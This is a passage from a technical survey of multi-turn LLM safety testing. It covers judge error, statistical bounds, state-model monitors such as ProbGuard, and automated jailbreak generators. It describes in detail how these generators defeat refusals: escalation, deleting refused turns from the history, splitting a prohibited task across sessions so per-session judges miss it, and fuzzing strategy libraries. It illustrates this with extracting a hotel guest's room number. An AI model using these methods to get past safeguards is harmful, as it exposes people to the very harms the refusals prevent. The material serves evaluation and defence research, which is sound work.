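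Suppose the hotel assistant never gives out a room number, but the judge wrongly flags 1 percent of safe conversations. If the judge's errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm grows with the number of conversations, just as the chance of a successful attack grows with repeated attempts. It is about 10 percent for ten conversations and 63 percent for a hundred. With the 12 percent false-positive rate from *ATTCK-R*, it would be 72 percent for ten. The attack success rate counts a goal as achieved if any attempt is flagged, so false alarms can push it towards 100 percent on a system that never fails. AgentEval wrongly flags 3 to 7 percent of correct behaviour, which would have the same effect in a long search.

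In practice, a judge tends to make the same mistake on similar replies, so the rate may rise more slowly. But an attack generator that picks each message using the judge's scores may increasingly send messages that elicit harmless replies the judge mistakes for harmful ones.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) examined this problem in single-turn attacks on four open models. One of the attacks, Best-of-N, makes up to 10,000 attempts per request and keeps the reply that a judge rates most likely to be harmful. The researchers had people label 6,642 replies that one judge had flagged. By the paper's counts, only 1,437 (22 percent) were harmful. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, four other judges did only slightly better than chance on average.

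Judges do worse on this sample than they would on all replies because it leaves out the obvious refusals. But the flagged replies determine the reported success rate, so errors among them matter most.

A tester who knows the error rates can partly correct for them. If p is the true failure rate, α the false-positive rate and β the false-negative rate, the judge will report a failure rate of

r = p(1 − β) + (1 − p)α,

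which gives

p = (r − α) / (1 − α − β).

If a judge wrongly flags 12 percent of safe conversations and misses 15 percent of failures, a reported failure rate of 20 percent corresponds to a true rate of about 11 percent. *ATTCK-R* puts the resulting error in its success rates at about 2.5 percentage points either way. With these rates of misjudgment, the error stays that small only when the true failure rate is between about 35 and 54 percent, where the two kinds of mistake nearly cancel. If only 1 percent of conversations fail, the judge flags 12.7 percent, and only about one in fifteen of those is a real failure. A judge that is adequate for comparing models that fail often can therefore be useless for measuring one that rarely fails.

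*A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends multiplying the reported success rate by the share of flags that are real, and collecting several flagged replies for each request. In the example with a 1 percent false-positive rate and a hundred attempts, requiring two flags lowers the chance of a false result from 63 to 26 percent. When failures are rare, a person can also read every flagged conversation, which removes most false positives but doesn't catch failures the judge missed.

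### What a series of clean runs proves

Even with a perfect oracle, one passing run says little about a system with random replies. If a conversation fails with probability p, all of n independent runs will pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. When this is below 5 percent, the tester can rule out p with 95 percent confidence. Setting it equal to 0.05 gives the highest failure rate that n clean runs leave open:

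p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3.

| Independent runs without a failure | Highest failure rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If each pair of state and topic is tested twenty times, as in the earlier test plan, a pair that fails 14 percent of the time has a 5 percent chance of passing every run. Out of 800 such pairs, about 40 would show no failures.

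A limit on the chance of failure is valid only if the runs are independent. Fifty conversations of ten turns each count as 50 runs, not 500, because the turns in a conversation affect one another. Notes carried between conversations can also make the runs dependent. If runs branch from one saved history, the limit applies only to what happens after the branch point.

If the judge finds no failures in n runs, the 95 percent upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n, provided the judge catches every failure. If it misses a share β of failures, the limit rises to about 3 / (n(1 − β)). For 300 runs, missing 15 percent of failures raises the limit from 1.0 to 1.2 percent, and missing 90 percent raises it to 10 percent.

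When some runs fail, the tester can use the Clopper–Pearson method to calculate a range for the true failure rate. Five failures in 50 runs give a 95 percent confidence interval of 3.3 to 21.8 percent, and ten failures in 50 give 10.0 to 33.7 percent. A tester who sees five failures after one history and ten after another therefore has only weak evidence that the histories lead to different states.

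### A chain with a weakened state

Repeated runs measure how often conversations of a given length fail. To estimate the risk at other lengths, a tester can use a Markov chain, which gives the probability of each next state from the current one. The following invented chain has three states:

| Current state | Guarded next turn | Weakened next turn | Failed next turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarded | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
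| Weakened | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Failed | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A failure counts permanently, so the chain never leaves that state. If g, w and f are the probabilities of the three states after t turns, the probabilities after the next turn are

- g′ = 0.9g + 0.3w
- w′ = 0.1g + 0.5w
- f′ = f + 0.2w

Every conversation starts out guarded:

| Turns | Guarded | Weakened | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0% | 10.0% | 0% |
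| 2 | 84.0% | 14.0% | 2.0% |
| 3 | 79.8% | 15.4% | 4.8% |
| 5 | 73.5% | 15.5% | 11.0% |
| 10 | 61.2% | 13.2% | 25.6% |

Testing isolated prompts can't reveal this failure, because it can't happen in the first turn. It takes 30 turns on average. The chance of failure within five turns is 42 percent from the weakened state, almost four times the 11 percent from the guarded state. A tester who can recognise weakened conversations and start from them will find failures much faster.

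Suppose the tester can't tell the guarded state from the weakened state and treats them as one. In five-turn conversations, an average of 2.3 percent of the turns that begin without a failure end in one. Applying this rate to ten turns predicts a failure rate of 20.5 percent, but the true rate is 25.6 percent. The estimate is too low because the first turn is always safe and the second is almost always safe, while each later turn has about a 3.5 percent risk of failure.

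The opposite error is to assume the worst state throughout. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) points out that if a method guarantees only a probability p of staying safe in any one turn, the guarantee for k turns shrinks to pᵏ. In the invented chain, the weakened state is the worst, with a 0.8 chance of staying safe in a turn. Over ten turns, that guarantees only a 10.7 percent chance of safety, although the real chance is 74.4 percent. The paper instead divides conversations into modes, calculates separate limits for staying safely in a mode and for moving safely between modes, and then looks for the worst path through them.

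### ProbGuard's learned chain

ProbGuard learns such a chain from recordings and uses it while an agent is running. Each state is a set of true-or-false facts chosen by someone who knows the domain. For a household robot, the facts might be whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen and whether it has been away too long. ProbGuard counts how often one state followed another to estimate the probability of each transition. In one example, the robot was in the kitchen with the stove off 184 times and turned the stove on next in 31 of them, so the estimated probability is 16.8 percent.

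A plain count would give zero probability to any step that never appeared in the recordings. ProbGuard therefore adds one to the count of every step that is physically possible. If a state occurred n times, a particular next state followed it m times, and k next states are possible, the estimate is

(m + 1) / (n + k).

Suppose a tester has seen the weakened state 40 times without a failure. With three possible next states, the estimated probability of failure is 1/43, or about 2.3 percent.

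At each step, ProbGuard calculates the probability that the rest of the run will stay safe. If that probability falls below a chosen threshold, ProbGuard stops the agent or adds a warning to its prompt. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues tested ProbGuard on simulated household tasks with an agent running on GPT-4o-mini.

| Intervention | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6% | 59.4% |
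| Stop below 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop below 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop below 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop below 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn below 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

The strictest setting prevented nearly all unsafe runs, but it also stopped the agent from finishing more than four fifths of the tasks it would otherwise have completed. Warnings prevented about two thirds of the unsafe runs and reduced the number of completed tasks by only a fifth.

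In seven driving scenarios, ProbGuard gave a warning before every violation. At a threshold of 0.3, it raised no false alarms on safe drives, but the warning time ranged from 0.01 to 15.84 seconds. At 0.7, the longest warning time was 38.66 seconds, but this means little because every safe drive also triggered an alarm.

The researchers learned each chain from only 30 runs. They calculate that for the driving chains, it would take between 185 and 1,016 runs to estimate the probability of safety to within ten percentage points with 95 percent confidence. A stronger guarantee for the household chains would take between 530 and about 100,000 runs. The results suggest that a rough chain can give useful warnings, but its probabilities are not guaranteed to be accurate.

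Wang, Poskitt and colleagues note that a chain assumes the future depends only on the current state, so its estimates will be biased if the facts chosen to describe that state leave out something that matters. More runs wouldn't correct this bias. A chain for the hotel that recorded only the last reply would have this problem. The researchers didn't test chat, where such facts are harder to define than whether a stove is on. A chat tester could check a learned chain by using five-turn conversations to predict the failure rate after ten turns, then comparing the prediction with the rate in actual ten-turn conversations.

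### Limits on the failure rate of random conversations

A tester can also estimate the chance of failure without defining any states of the chatbot. In *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?*, Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) sampled random conversations and calculated an interval for the share that fail, an approach they call statistical certification.

They took 68 harmful goals from HarmBench, a public test set, 28 about chemical and biological harm and 40 about cybercrime. For each goal, language models wrote related but less harmful questions, and the researchers kept 100. They linked two questions in a graph if their meanings were similar but not nearly identical. A Markov process then chose five questions for each conversation without repeating any. The researchers used four ways of choosing:

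- Pick questions at random, and put a known jailbreak text before each with a probability of 20 percent.
- Follow links through the graph to any final question.
- Follow links to a final question close to the harmful goal.
- Follow links and adapt, favouring questions closer to the goal after an answer and further from it after a refusal.

Fifty conversations were run for each goal and method. GPT-4o judged the replies, and a conversation failed if any reply revealed the harmful information. The table gives the median 95 percent intervals for three of the eight combinations of subject and method.

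| Model | Chemical and biological, adaptive | Cybercrime, random with jailbreak text | Cybercrime, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nova Premier | 0.5–13.7% | 0–7.1% | 0–7.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.1–10.6% | 2.8–20.5% | 19.5–46.7% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 10.1–33.7% | 8.6–31.4% | 31.8–60.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.6–40.3% | 37.4–66.3% | 39.3–68.2% |
| Mistral Large | 45.2–73.5% | 65.2–89.2% | 56.5–83.0% |
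| DeepSeek-R1 | 21.2–48.8% | 72.1–93.5% | 54.3–81.3% |

If none of 50 runs fails, the Clopper–Pearson interval for the chance of failure is 0 to 7.1 percent. Its upper limit is higher than the 5.8 percent given by the simpler rule because the interval divides the 5 percent chance of error between its two ends.

A hundred questions can form about nine billion five-turn conversations. A sample of fifty is enough to calculate an interval for the chance of failure, because the interval's width depends on the sample size and not on the number of possible conversations. But the interval covers only the average chance of failure over conversations chosen by the sampling method. For Claude Sonnet 4 on cybercrime, the adaptive method gives a much higher interval than random questions with jailbreak text, although the model and the questions are the same. Neither interval applies to ordinary users,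 who choose their messages differently, or to an attacker who searches for the worst conversation. Even when the interval is near zero, there could be a sequence of questions that fails every time but that the method rarely chooses.

The intervals also depend on GPT-4o's verdicts being correct. If the judge wrongly flagged 1 percent of safe replies, about 5 percent of safe five-turn conversations would count as failures. More samples would narrow the interval without correcting this error. The confidence level applies to each interval separately. With 68 goals and four methods, each model has 272 intervals, and up to about 14 of them could be expected to miss the true value.

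Wang and colleagues compared the results with two simpler tests. One sent each question in a new conversation, and the other kept the questions in the five-question sequences that the language models had originally written. For DeepSeek-R1 on cybercrime, the lower end of the interval was more than five percentage points above the isolated-question failure rate in 157 of 160 cases. But the longer conversations had five chances to fail, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of history. The fixed sequences also had five turns, and the lower end exceeded their failure rate by the same margin in only 22 of the 160 cases, and in none for Nova Premier. Random sampling gave clearer statistics but seldom proved a higher risk than the fixed sequences showed.

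The calculations are simple but easy to get wrong in code. *Lumos* (2025) presents a programming language for specifying such tests, with the statistical part built in. When its researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write two of the multi-turn tests in ordinary Python, the programs had no common structure and included incorrect calculations of the certified limits.

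## How automated attack generators search and how often they succeed

An attack generator searches for a conversation that fails, using the target model's replies to decide what to try next, whereas random sampling estimates how often one kind of conversation fails. Published success rates for the same attack on the same model range from under 10 percent to over 70 percent, so interpreting a rate requires knowing how the generator searches and how its designers counted successes.

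### The loop that generators share

Li and colleagues' review of 45 multi-turn attack methods describes one loop that fits them all. A planner chooses a strategy, a writer turns it into the next message, the target replies, and a judge scores the reply against the goal. If the score is too low, the generator revises the message or the strategy and tries again. One language model often does the planning, writing and revising.

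If sₜ is the judge's score at turn t, τ the score that counts as success and N the turn limit, the attack succeeds when

sₜ ≥ τ for some t ≤ N.

The limit N applies to turns, so a generator that runs Kₜ conversations in parallel at turn t sends K₁ + … + K_N messages in total. For example, five parallel conversations of seven turns take 35 messages, although a paper may report the budget as "seven turns".

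Suppose a generator is used to get a guest's room number from the hotel assistant. It claims to be a relative (C) and asks for the number (R), and the assistant refuses. The generator then asks a general question (G) and repeats the request. If the refused exchange stays in the history, the conversation is C, R, G, R, and the assistant refuses again because it has disregarded the claim since its first refusal. If the generator deletes the refused exchange, the assistant receives C, G, R and gives the room number. Several generators delete refused exchanges in this way, which their designers call backtracking. Backtracking requires an interface that lets the tester supply the complete history.

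### Four kinds of search

Li and colleagues sort the methods by what the attacker varies. The counts below come from their labels.

| Kind | What the attacker varies | Methods, out of 45 | What a monitor has to see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalation | The content of successive messages | 40 | The whole conversation |
| Strategy refinement | The plan behind the messages | 32 | The whole conversation |
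| Branching | Several related conversations, with results from one guiding the others | 8 | All the branches together |
| Session splitting | How to divide the goal among separate conversations | 3 | Linked conversations |

The kinds overlap, and 33 of the 45 methods have more than one label. Two reviewers labeled the methods independently, agreed on 40, and settled the rest by discussion. The review's own experiments cover only escalation and strategy refinement, because the researchers found no implementations of the other two kinds that suited controlled tests. This leaves the least evidence about the attacks that are hardest for a monitor to notice.

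### Escalation

Crescendo starts with a harmless topic and moves towards the goal one message at a time. In the version that Zhang and colleagues tested, an attacker model with fixed instructions and a few examples writes each message based on the conversation so far. If the judge gives the reply the lowest of five scores, the attacker rewrites the message. Otherwise it moves on to the next turn. Crescendo keeps nothing between conversations, so a second attempt differs from the first only because the attacker model's output is partly random.

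ActorAttack plans more in advance. Before the conversation begins, a language model lists "actors" connected with the prohibited subject and writes a series of questions about each. ActorBreaker, a later method by the same researchers, rewrites a question when the target refuses it. If the last turn also fails, it starts a new conversation about another actor. It carries the list of untried actors from one attempt to the next.

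Li and colleagues measured how much each part of ActorAttack contributes. Success on three target models rose as they increased the number of actors, which serve as starting points for the attack, from one to five, but each extra actor added less. Removing the step in which the attacker model reasons from a harmless question to the goal lowered success much more than using fewer actors did.

Zhang and colleagues found something similar when they swapped parts among five generators. Replacing Crescendo's message writer with another method's reduced its success substantially. Changing how it rewrote messages or when it retried had a smaller effect. Crescendo and X-Teaming, the two strongest methods under equal conditions, both write each message after seeing the previous reply. The other three write a series of messages first and adjust it only when something goes wrong.

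### Strategy refinement

GOAT (Generative Offensive Agent Tester) gives an attacker model a set of predefined strategies to search over. The attacker uses the whole conversation as its memory. After a failed attempt, it assesses what went wrong based on the target's replies and chooses what to try next.

X-Teaming divides the work among several models. A planner writes plans, each with a persona, a setting, an approach and a list of steps. Other models write the messages, score the replies, and use written criticism to improve messages whose replies score poorly. If a plan fails, X-Teaming can restart with another.

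To find out what this planning adds, Li and colleagues tested three forms of X-Teaming on the 100 requests in JailbreakBench. The simplest followed one fixed plan. The second usually picked the plan with the best scores so far and occasionally tried another at random. In the third, an attacker model chose what to do next based on the full history. All three had seven turns and the same number of retries.

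| Target model | One fixed plan | Plans chosen by score | Plans chosen by an attacker model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77% | 81% | 98% |
| GPT-4o | 54% | 64% | 82% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 47% | 60% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 27% | 34% | 47% |

More adaptive planning helped on every target, although the three forms differ in several ways at once.

Having a large collection of plans may matter less than it seems. Zhang and colleagues ran Crescendo's message writer 15 times with the same fixed instructions, and X-Teaming's 15 times with a different plan each time. Crescendo reached a high success rate within the first few runs, and X-Teaming eventually caught up. Against Llama 3 70B, X-Teaming's opening messages varied slightly more between runs than Crescendo's, but averaged over all turns, the two methods' messages varied equally.

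### Fuzzing combinations of strategies

*Knowledge-Driven Multi-Turn Jailbreaking on Large Language Models* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) presents Mastermind, which applies fuzzing to strategies. It first builds a library of strategies by attacking one model, Llama 3.3 70B, with 200 practice requests. After each successful conversation, a language model extracts the general strategies used, leaving out the details of the request. Mastermind then groups similar strategies and merges duplicates.

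A test case is a row of zeros and ones, with one position for each strategy in the library. If the library had five strategies, 10100 would mean "use the first and the third". To run the test, Mastermind turns the chosen strategies into a plan, holds a conversation with the target and records the judge's highest score.

Twenty strategies allow more than a million combinations, and testing each one takes a whole conversation, so Mastermind starts its search with combinations that worked on similar requests. It selects high-scoring combinations as parents and creates a new one by taking each position from either parent with equal probability. For example, parents 10100 and 01100 can produce 00100, 01100, 10100 or 11100. Mastermind then flips each position with a small probability, adding or removing strategies at random.

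Mastermind's attacks succeeded on an average of 87 percent of 200 HarmBench requests across 15 models, with GPT-4o as the judge, compared with 70 percent for X-Teaming. On GPT-5, the hardest target, Mastermind succeeded on 60 percent and X-Teaming on 44 percent. In a smaller test on GPT-5, Mastermind's message writer had a 30 percent success rate without a planner or library. Mastermind's strategies also worked on models other than the one they came from, with 95 percent success on Qwen 2.5 72B.

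### Branches and separate sessions

Tempest runs several conversations at once and extends them at each turn with alternative messages. When the target partly complies in one branch, Tempest uses that partial answer to plan others. NEXUS first builds a network of topics related to the goal, then uses the target's replies to choose a path of questions through it. Both keep information from abandoned branches that a generator restricted to one conversation would not collect.

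Session splitting spreads an attack across several conversations, none of which looks like a failure on its own. *Prompt, Divide, and Conquer*, one of three such methods, divides a prohibited programming task into functions, requests them separately and assembles the results. It searches over ways to divide the task. A judge that reads one session at a time could pass all of them, so the tester has to score the assembled result.

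### What to keep after a refusal

Most generators give the attacker and the target the same history, but R³, the method in *Reject, Remember, Retry* (Novikova, Huang and colleagues, 2026), keeps separate ones. A judge scores each of the target's replies for risk from 0 to 100. If the score isn't higher than the best so far, R³ deletes the exchange from the target's history and gives the attacker a short note on what it tried and why it failed. This removes the refusal from the target's context, and the attacker can use the note to avoid repeating the mistake.

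The researchers allowed every method 20 messages per run, including deleted ones. On HarmBench requests to GPT-4o, R³ with the larger of two attacker models succeeded on 24.4 percent in a single run. Crescendo, GOAT and ActorAttack reached at most 15.6 percent after five runs, so R³'s advantage didn't come from more attempts. The researchers removed parts of R³ and traced most of the gain to its notes on rejected turns.

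Repetition alone helped little. GOAT's success rate rose from 10.0 percent with one run to 15.6 percent with five. If every attempt had been independent and had the same chance of success, five runs would have given 41 percent.

The risk score was a poor guide to progress. Novikova and colleagues found that it worked as a threshold, but that attacks stalled near the top of the scale when the score had to rise every time. With the hotel assistant, this requirement would also cause problems at the bottom of the scale. The assistant's replies to C and G disclose nothing, so neither would raise the score, and R³ would delete the two messages that make the disclosure possible, at least until it ran out of retries.

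### Training an attacker

A generator can also learn by changing the attacker model itself. In December 2025, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations*, described EMBER, which trains a small attacker model by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error with rewards. For each opening, the attacker writes several alternatives, and a program or language model gives each result a reward r. In the basic version, training makes an alternative more or less likely in proportion to

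(r − μ) / σ,

where μ is the group's average reward and σ its standard deviation. If two of eight alternatives succeed and success earns a reward of 1, the successes get +1.73 and the failures −0.58. If all eight fail, the rewards are equal and the attacker learns nothing. For a failure with a 1 percent chance per attempt, that happens in 92 percent of groups, so this kind of search has difficulty getting started on rare failures.

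Huang and colleagues tested EMBER on five open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. EMBER tried to make each model retract a correct answer, ignore a preference the user had stated earlier, and produce harmful text from AdvBench, a public collection. Only the third task tested safety. The study reports average success rates of 45, 19 and 77 percent on the three tasks, in that order, after a few thousand queries, while static tests "find few or even no failure cases".

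Averages calculated from the study's detailed results give a more mixed picture:

| Task | Static benchmark | Untrained attacker | Trained, one message | Trained, two messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retract a correct answer | 4.4% | 1.9% | 41.8% | 38.7% |
| Ignore a stated preference | 25.0% | 7.7% | 14.6% | 19.3% |
| Produce harmful text | Not tested | 3.8% | 76.8% | 35.0% |

The study's headline figures match those from taking the better trained version for each model. The claim about static tests holds on the first task, where four of the five models failed almost none of them while EMBER still found many failures. On the second task, the static tests found more failures on average than EMBER did, although there were only 20 static tests. The 77 percent figure on the safety task comes almost entirely from an attacker that sends a single message.

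In a separate test on the first task, the attacker succeeded less often as the number of messages it had to write rose from one to three. Huang and colleagues suggest that more messages make it harder to work out during training which one earned the reward. EMBER also tends to settle on one successful pattern and use it everywhere, so a high success rate may represent many copies of the same failure. The researchers scored the attacker on the first task using the same 73 openings it had trained on, but training on just one of them still gave a success rate of about 30 percent.

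### STAR's comparison with earlier attacks

*State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction* compares STAR with earlier methods on HarmBench. The table shows four of the multi-turn methods and is now mainly of historical interest.

| Method | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 46.0% | 50.0% | Not given | 60.0% | 62.0% |
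| ActorAttack | 84.5% | 66.5% | 42.1% | 79.0% | 85.0% |
| X-Teaming | 94.3% | 67.9% | 87.4% | 85.5% | 84.9% |
| STAR | 94.5% | 74.0% | 96.1% | 89.0% | 85.5% |

STAR has the highest figure in every column, but its leads over X-Teaming on GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B are less than one percentage point. The test set had 50 requests. If 47 succeed, the 95 percent confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 83 to 99 percent, so leads this small could easily be due to chance.

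The figures also come from different tests. STAR's researchers ran X-Teaming only on Llama-3-8B and took its other results from the X-Teaming paper. The 94.3 percent for GPT-4o matches 150 successes out of 159, the size of the HarmBench subset that Zhang and colleagues trace to X-Teaming. A single run on 50 requests can produce only even percentages, so STAR's own 94.5 percent must be an average of several runs or come from a different number of requests.

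Multi-turn attacks did not always beat single-message attacks. CodeAttack, which hides the request in computer code, had a 70.5 percent success rate on GPT-4o with one message, compared with 46.0 percent for Crescendo, a multi-turn attack.

### Why published success rates can't be ranked

Several papers ran the same attacks on GPT-4o and got very different results.

| Test | HarmBench requests | What counts as success | Budget | Crescendo | ActorAttack | X-Teaming |
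|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STAR | 50 | GPT-4o gives 5 out of 5 | 7 turns | 46.0% | 84.5% | 94.3% |
| Mastermind | 200 | GPT-4o marks the goal as met | 10 turns per conversation | 44% | 28% | 81% |
| Zhang and colleagues, original settings | 159 | The method's own judge decides | Up to 50 exchanges | 74.2% | 64.8% | 87.9% |
| Zhang and colleagues, equal limits | 159 | Three judges agree | Up to 10 exchanges | 67.3% | 19.5% | 59.8% |
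| Novikova and colleagues | A subset | CompassJudge-32B marks the goal as met | Five runs of up to 20 messages | 6.7–12.2% | 12.2–13.3% | Not tested |

Zhang and colleagues used ActorBreaker in place of ActorAttack. The ranges in the last row come from two attacker models. Even the ranking of the methods changes between comparisons. ActorAttack beats Crescendo by 38 points in STAR's comparison but loses to it by 16 in Mastermind's.

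Attack success rates depend partly on the choice of requests. When STAR repeated its tests on JailbreakBench with the same protocol, ActorAttack's success rate on GPT-4o fell from 84.5 to 46 percent, while X-Teaming's stayed at 94 percent. A set with more borderline requests, or more requests that suit one method, can change how the methods rank even when the models stay the same.

Success rates depend just as much on how success is defined. STAR counts an attack as successful only if it gets the top score on a five-point scale, while Li and colleagues' review accepts a 4. Chain of Attack, another escalation method, succeeded on 92.5 percent of requests to GPT-4o according to its own judge, but on 49.1 percent when Zhang and colleagues rejudged the same conversations and required three judges to agree. In STAR's comparison, its success rate is 17.5 percent.

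Budgets are hard to compare because papers count different things. Mastermind limits each conversation to ten turns, but the fuzzing loop starts a new conversation whenever a combination of strategies fails. Novikova and colleagues count every message, including deleted ones. ActorBreaker lost more than half of its successes on GPT-4o under Zhang and colleagues' stricter limits because it could no longer restart with new actors.

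The studies also used different attacker models. Novikova and colleagues used two Mistral models from February 2024, STAR used Qwen2.5-32B, and Mastermind used DeepSeek V3 with Gemma 3 27B. A weak attacker may partly explain the low rates in the last row of the table. The methods also differ in their access to the target's history. STAR replaces refusals in it and R³ deletes them, so both have an easier task than a method that must leave each refusal in place.

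A useful ranking needs one experiment that fixes all of these conditions. Zhang and colleagues came closest, using equal limits and three judges. Crescendo did best on GPT-4o and two Llama 3 models, while X-Teaming did best on GPT-5, with a success rate of 25.2 percent compared with Crescendo's 18.3 percent. These results hold only for that budget, those judges and those requests.

### Results on newer models

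Zhang and colleagues also combined Crescendo's message writer with X-Teaming's methods for rewriting and retrying. They tested this hybrid, called CrescendoX, alongside both original attacks on 21 models, with a controlled budget and a single judge that scored on a five-point scale. The table shows ten of the models.

| Target model | Crescendo | X-Teaming | CrescendoX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 68.6% | 74.2% | 88.7% |
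| GPT-4o | 78.6% | 81.8% | 84.3% |
| GPT-5 | 25.2% | 32.7% | 38.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30.8% | 3.1% | 24.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73.0% | 53.5% | 86.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 62.9% | 40.3% | 63.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 49.7% | 62.3% | 81.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64.8% | 73.0% | 82.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 36.5% | 39.6% | 52.2% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 58.5% | 47.8% | 73.4% |

Newer models were not always harder to attack. GPT-5 failed less than half as often as GPT-4o under CrescendoX, but Gemini 3 Flash failed slightly more often than GPT-4o. The developer seems to matter at least as much as the release date. For commercial models, the rates may also reflect filters around the model.

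A tester who uses only one generator can badly underestimate how vulnerable a model is. X-Teaming succeeded on only 3.1 percent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.5, while Crescendo, a simpler attack, succeeded on 30.8 percent.

Less evidence exists for models released in 2026, and little of it comes from multi-turn attacks. The strongest version of X-Teaming reached a 47 percent success rate on Gemini 3.1 Flash in Li and colleagues' experiment. Owiredu-Ashley's test of three recent models covered only 15 conversations.

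The largest test of newer models used single messages. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with 7,826 harmful requests. The strongest attack was TAP, in which an attacker model builds a tree of alternative wordings and continues with the most promising. An attack counted as successful only if at least four of five judges, each from a different company, confirmed it.

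| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| TAP, counting only attempts that got a reply | 10.1% | 9.7% | 12.1% |
| One persuasive rewording, without feedback | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |

Across both attacks, Fable 5 returned an empty reply to almost half of the attempts, which explains most of its advantage under TAP. Fable 5.1 did worse than Fable 5, especially against a single persuasive rewording, but Franco used a newer attacker model against Fable 5.1, so the size of the difference is uncertain. TAP's scorer recorded 477 successes against Fable 5, 247 of them at the first step, so a deeper search would probably have added little.

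These rates are far below those for GPT-4o, but they don't prove that newer models are safer in conversation. The attacks never built up a history, and the panel was strict, with its members confirming between 20 and 67 percent of the successes they reviewed. The figures are also weak evidence of progress over time. PAIR, a related attack that repeatedly rewrites one message, had success rates of 39 percent on GPT-4o and 3 percent on the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet in STAR's comparison, and 7.7 percent on Opus 4.8 in Franco's test.

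*AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) instead measures whether testers can find a universal jailbreak, defined as one that succeeds more than 75 percent of the time in at least one area of misuse. The testers found many for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro but none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. A model without a universal jailbreak can still fail on individual requests, as Fable 5 did in Franco's test, but an attacker would have to search again for many of them, which takes more effort.

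### Human red-teamers

In the review by Li and colleagues, only one of the 45 methods relies on red-teamers (people who attack a system to test it) to write the messages. It comes from a 2024 project on multi-turn human jailbreaks. The review classes it partly as branching because the red-teamers explored several lines of conversation and used what they learned in one to guide another.

*Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) cites that work, by the data company Scale AI, as evidence that human multi-turn attacks remained effective and that creativity still gave human attackers an advantage over automated defences. Scale AI's experiments are two years old, and both the target models and the attack generators have changed a great deal since.

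eBay's test of its financial assistant compared people and a program more directly. The human testers caused more failures per question than the program Neo, but Neo worked much faster and found roughly eight failures an hour to the people's 1.4. With only 11 failures in total, the difference per question could easily be chance. Neo is also a much simpler program than X-Teaming or Mastermind. To find out whether people still have an advantage over those generators, a study would have to give both the same requests, target models and judge, and report hours and cost alongside the number of messages.

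## Stateful testing and attack generators compared

An attack generator and a state-guided tester can send the same conversation but record different information from it. After a refusal, an attack generator keeps whatever might help the next attempt succeed. A state-guided tester also records the state the conversation had reached and the message it tried there, so the refusal counts as a test result. The table compares the typical form of each method.

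| | Attack generator | State-guided testing |
|---|---|---|
| Question answered | Can this method produce a failure for this goal? | Which states did the tests reach, and where did the system fail? |
| Knowledge needed beforehand | A goal, a judge and a capable attacker model, sometimes with practice attacks | A goal and a judge, plus message types, state labels and recordings or queries |
| Cost per failure | Low where failures are common | High at first, lower later if the model stays valid |
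| Variety of failures | Often many copies of one pattern | Spread over the known states, but blind to states that the labels merge |
| After a model update | The generator runs again and writes new conversations | The same tests run again, if their routes still work |
| Explanation of the cause | A transcript | Pairs of histories that lead to different replies |
| Meaning of a clean result | This generator failed within this budget | Each listed target passed a known number of tests |

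A clean result from either method does not rule out a failure elsewhere. The statistical limits on clean runs apply to both. Another attack generator may also do far better on the same goals, and the list of state-topic pairs used in stateful testing may be incomplete.

### What generators already have

The review by Li and colleagues gives a formal description that covers all 45 of its attack methods. In this description, a generator keeps its current strategy, the history of each conversation and any information shared between conversations. Generators therefore already have the adaptive sequences, branching and memory that a protocol fuzzer uses.

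However, these attack generators mostly store information about the attack rather than the target. Mastermind stores strategies that worked before, and NEXUS stores a network of topics related to the goal. A state model of the hotel assistant would instead record that the assistant refuses a request for the room number (R) after a general question (G), but gives the number after a claim to be a relative (C) followed by G.

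The loop in the review also ends as soon as the judge's score reaches the threshold. This is sensible for finding one failure, but it means a run finds at most one per goal and never lists the states it missed. The failing conversation contains every message the generator sent, including any that weren't needed to cause the failure.

### Trials with equal budgets

No published trial appears to have compared state-guided with unguided multi-turn safety testing under equal budgets. Three studies come close, but each leaves out something important.

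The closest comparison is by Lin and colleagues, who tested four versions of AgentEval. Each version had the same discovery budget and models, and at most 50 boundary tests per agent. The table gives total tokens and confirmed faults per repetition across the four customer service agents. It also includes AgentEval's functional tests, which repeat ordinary workflows from the recordings and don't use the graph.

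| Tests | Tokens | Confirmed faults | Tokens per confirmed fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary tests, recordings only | 93.6 million | 6.4 | 14.6 million |
| Boundary tests, random turns | 113.5 million | 7.8 | 14.6 million |
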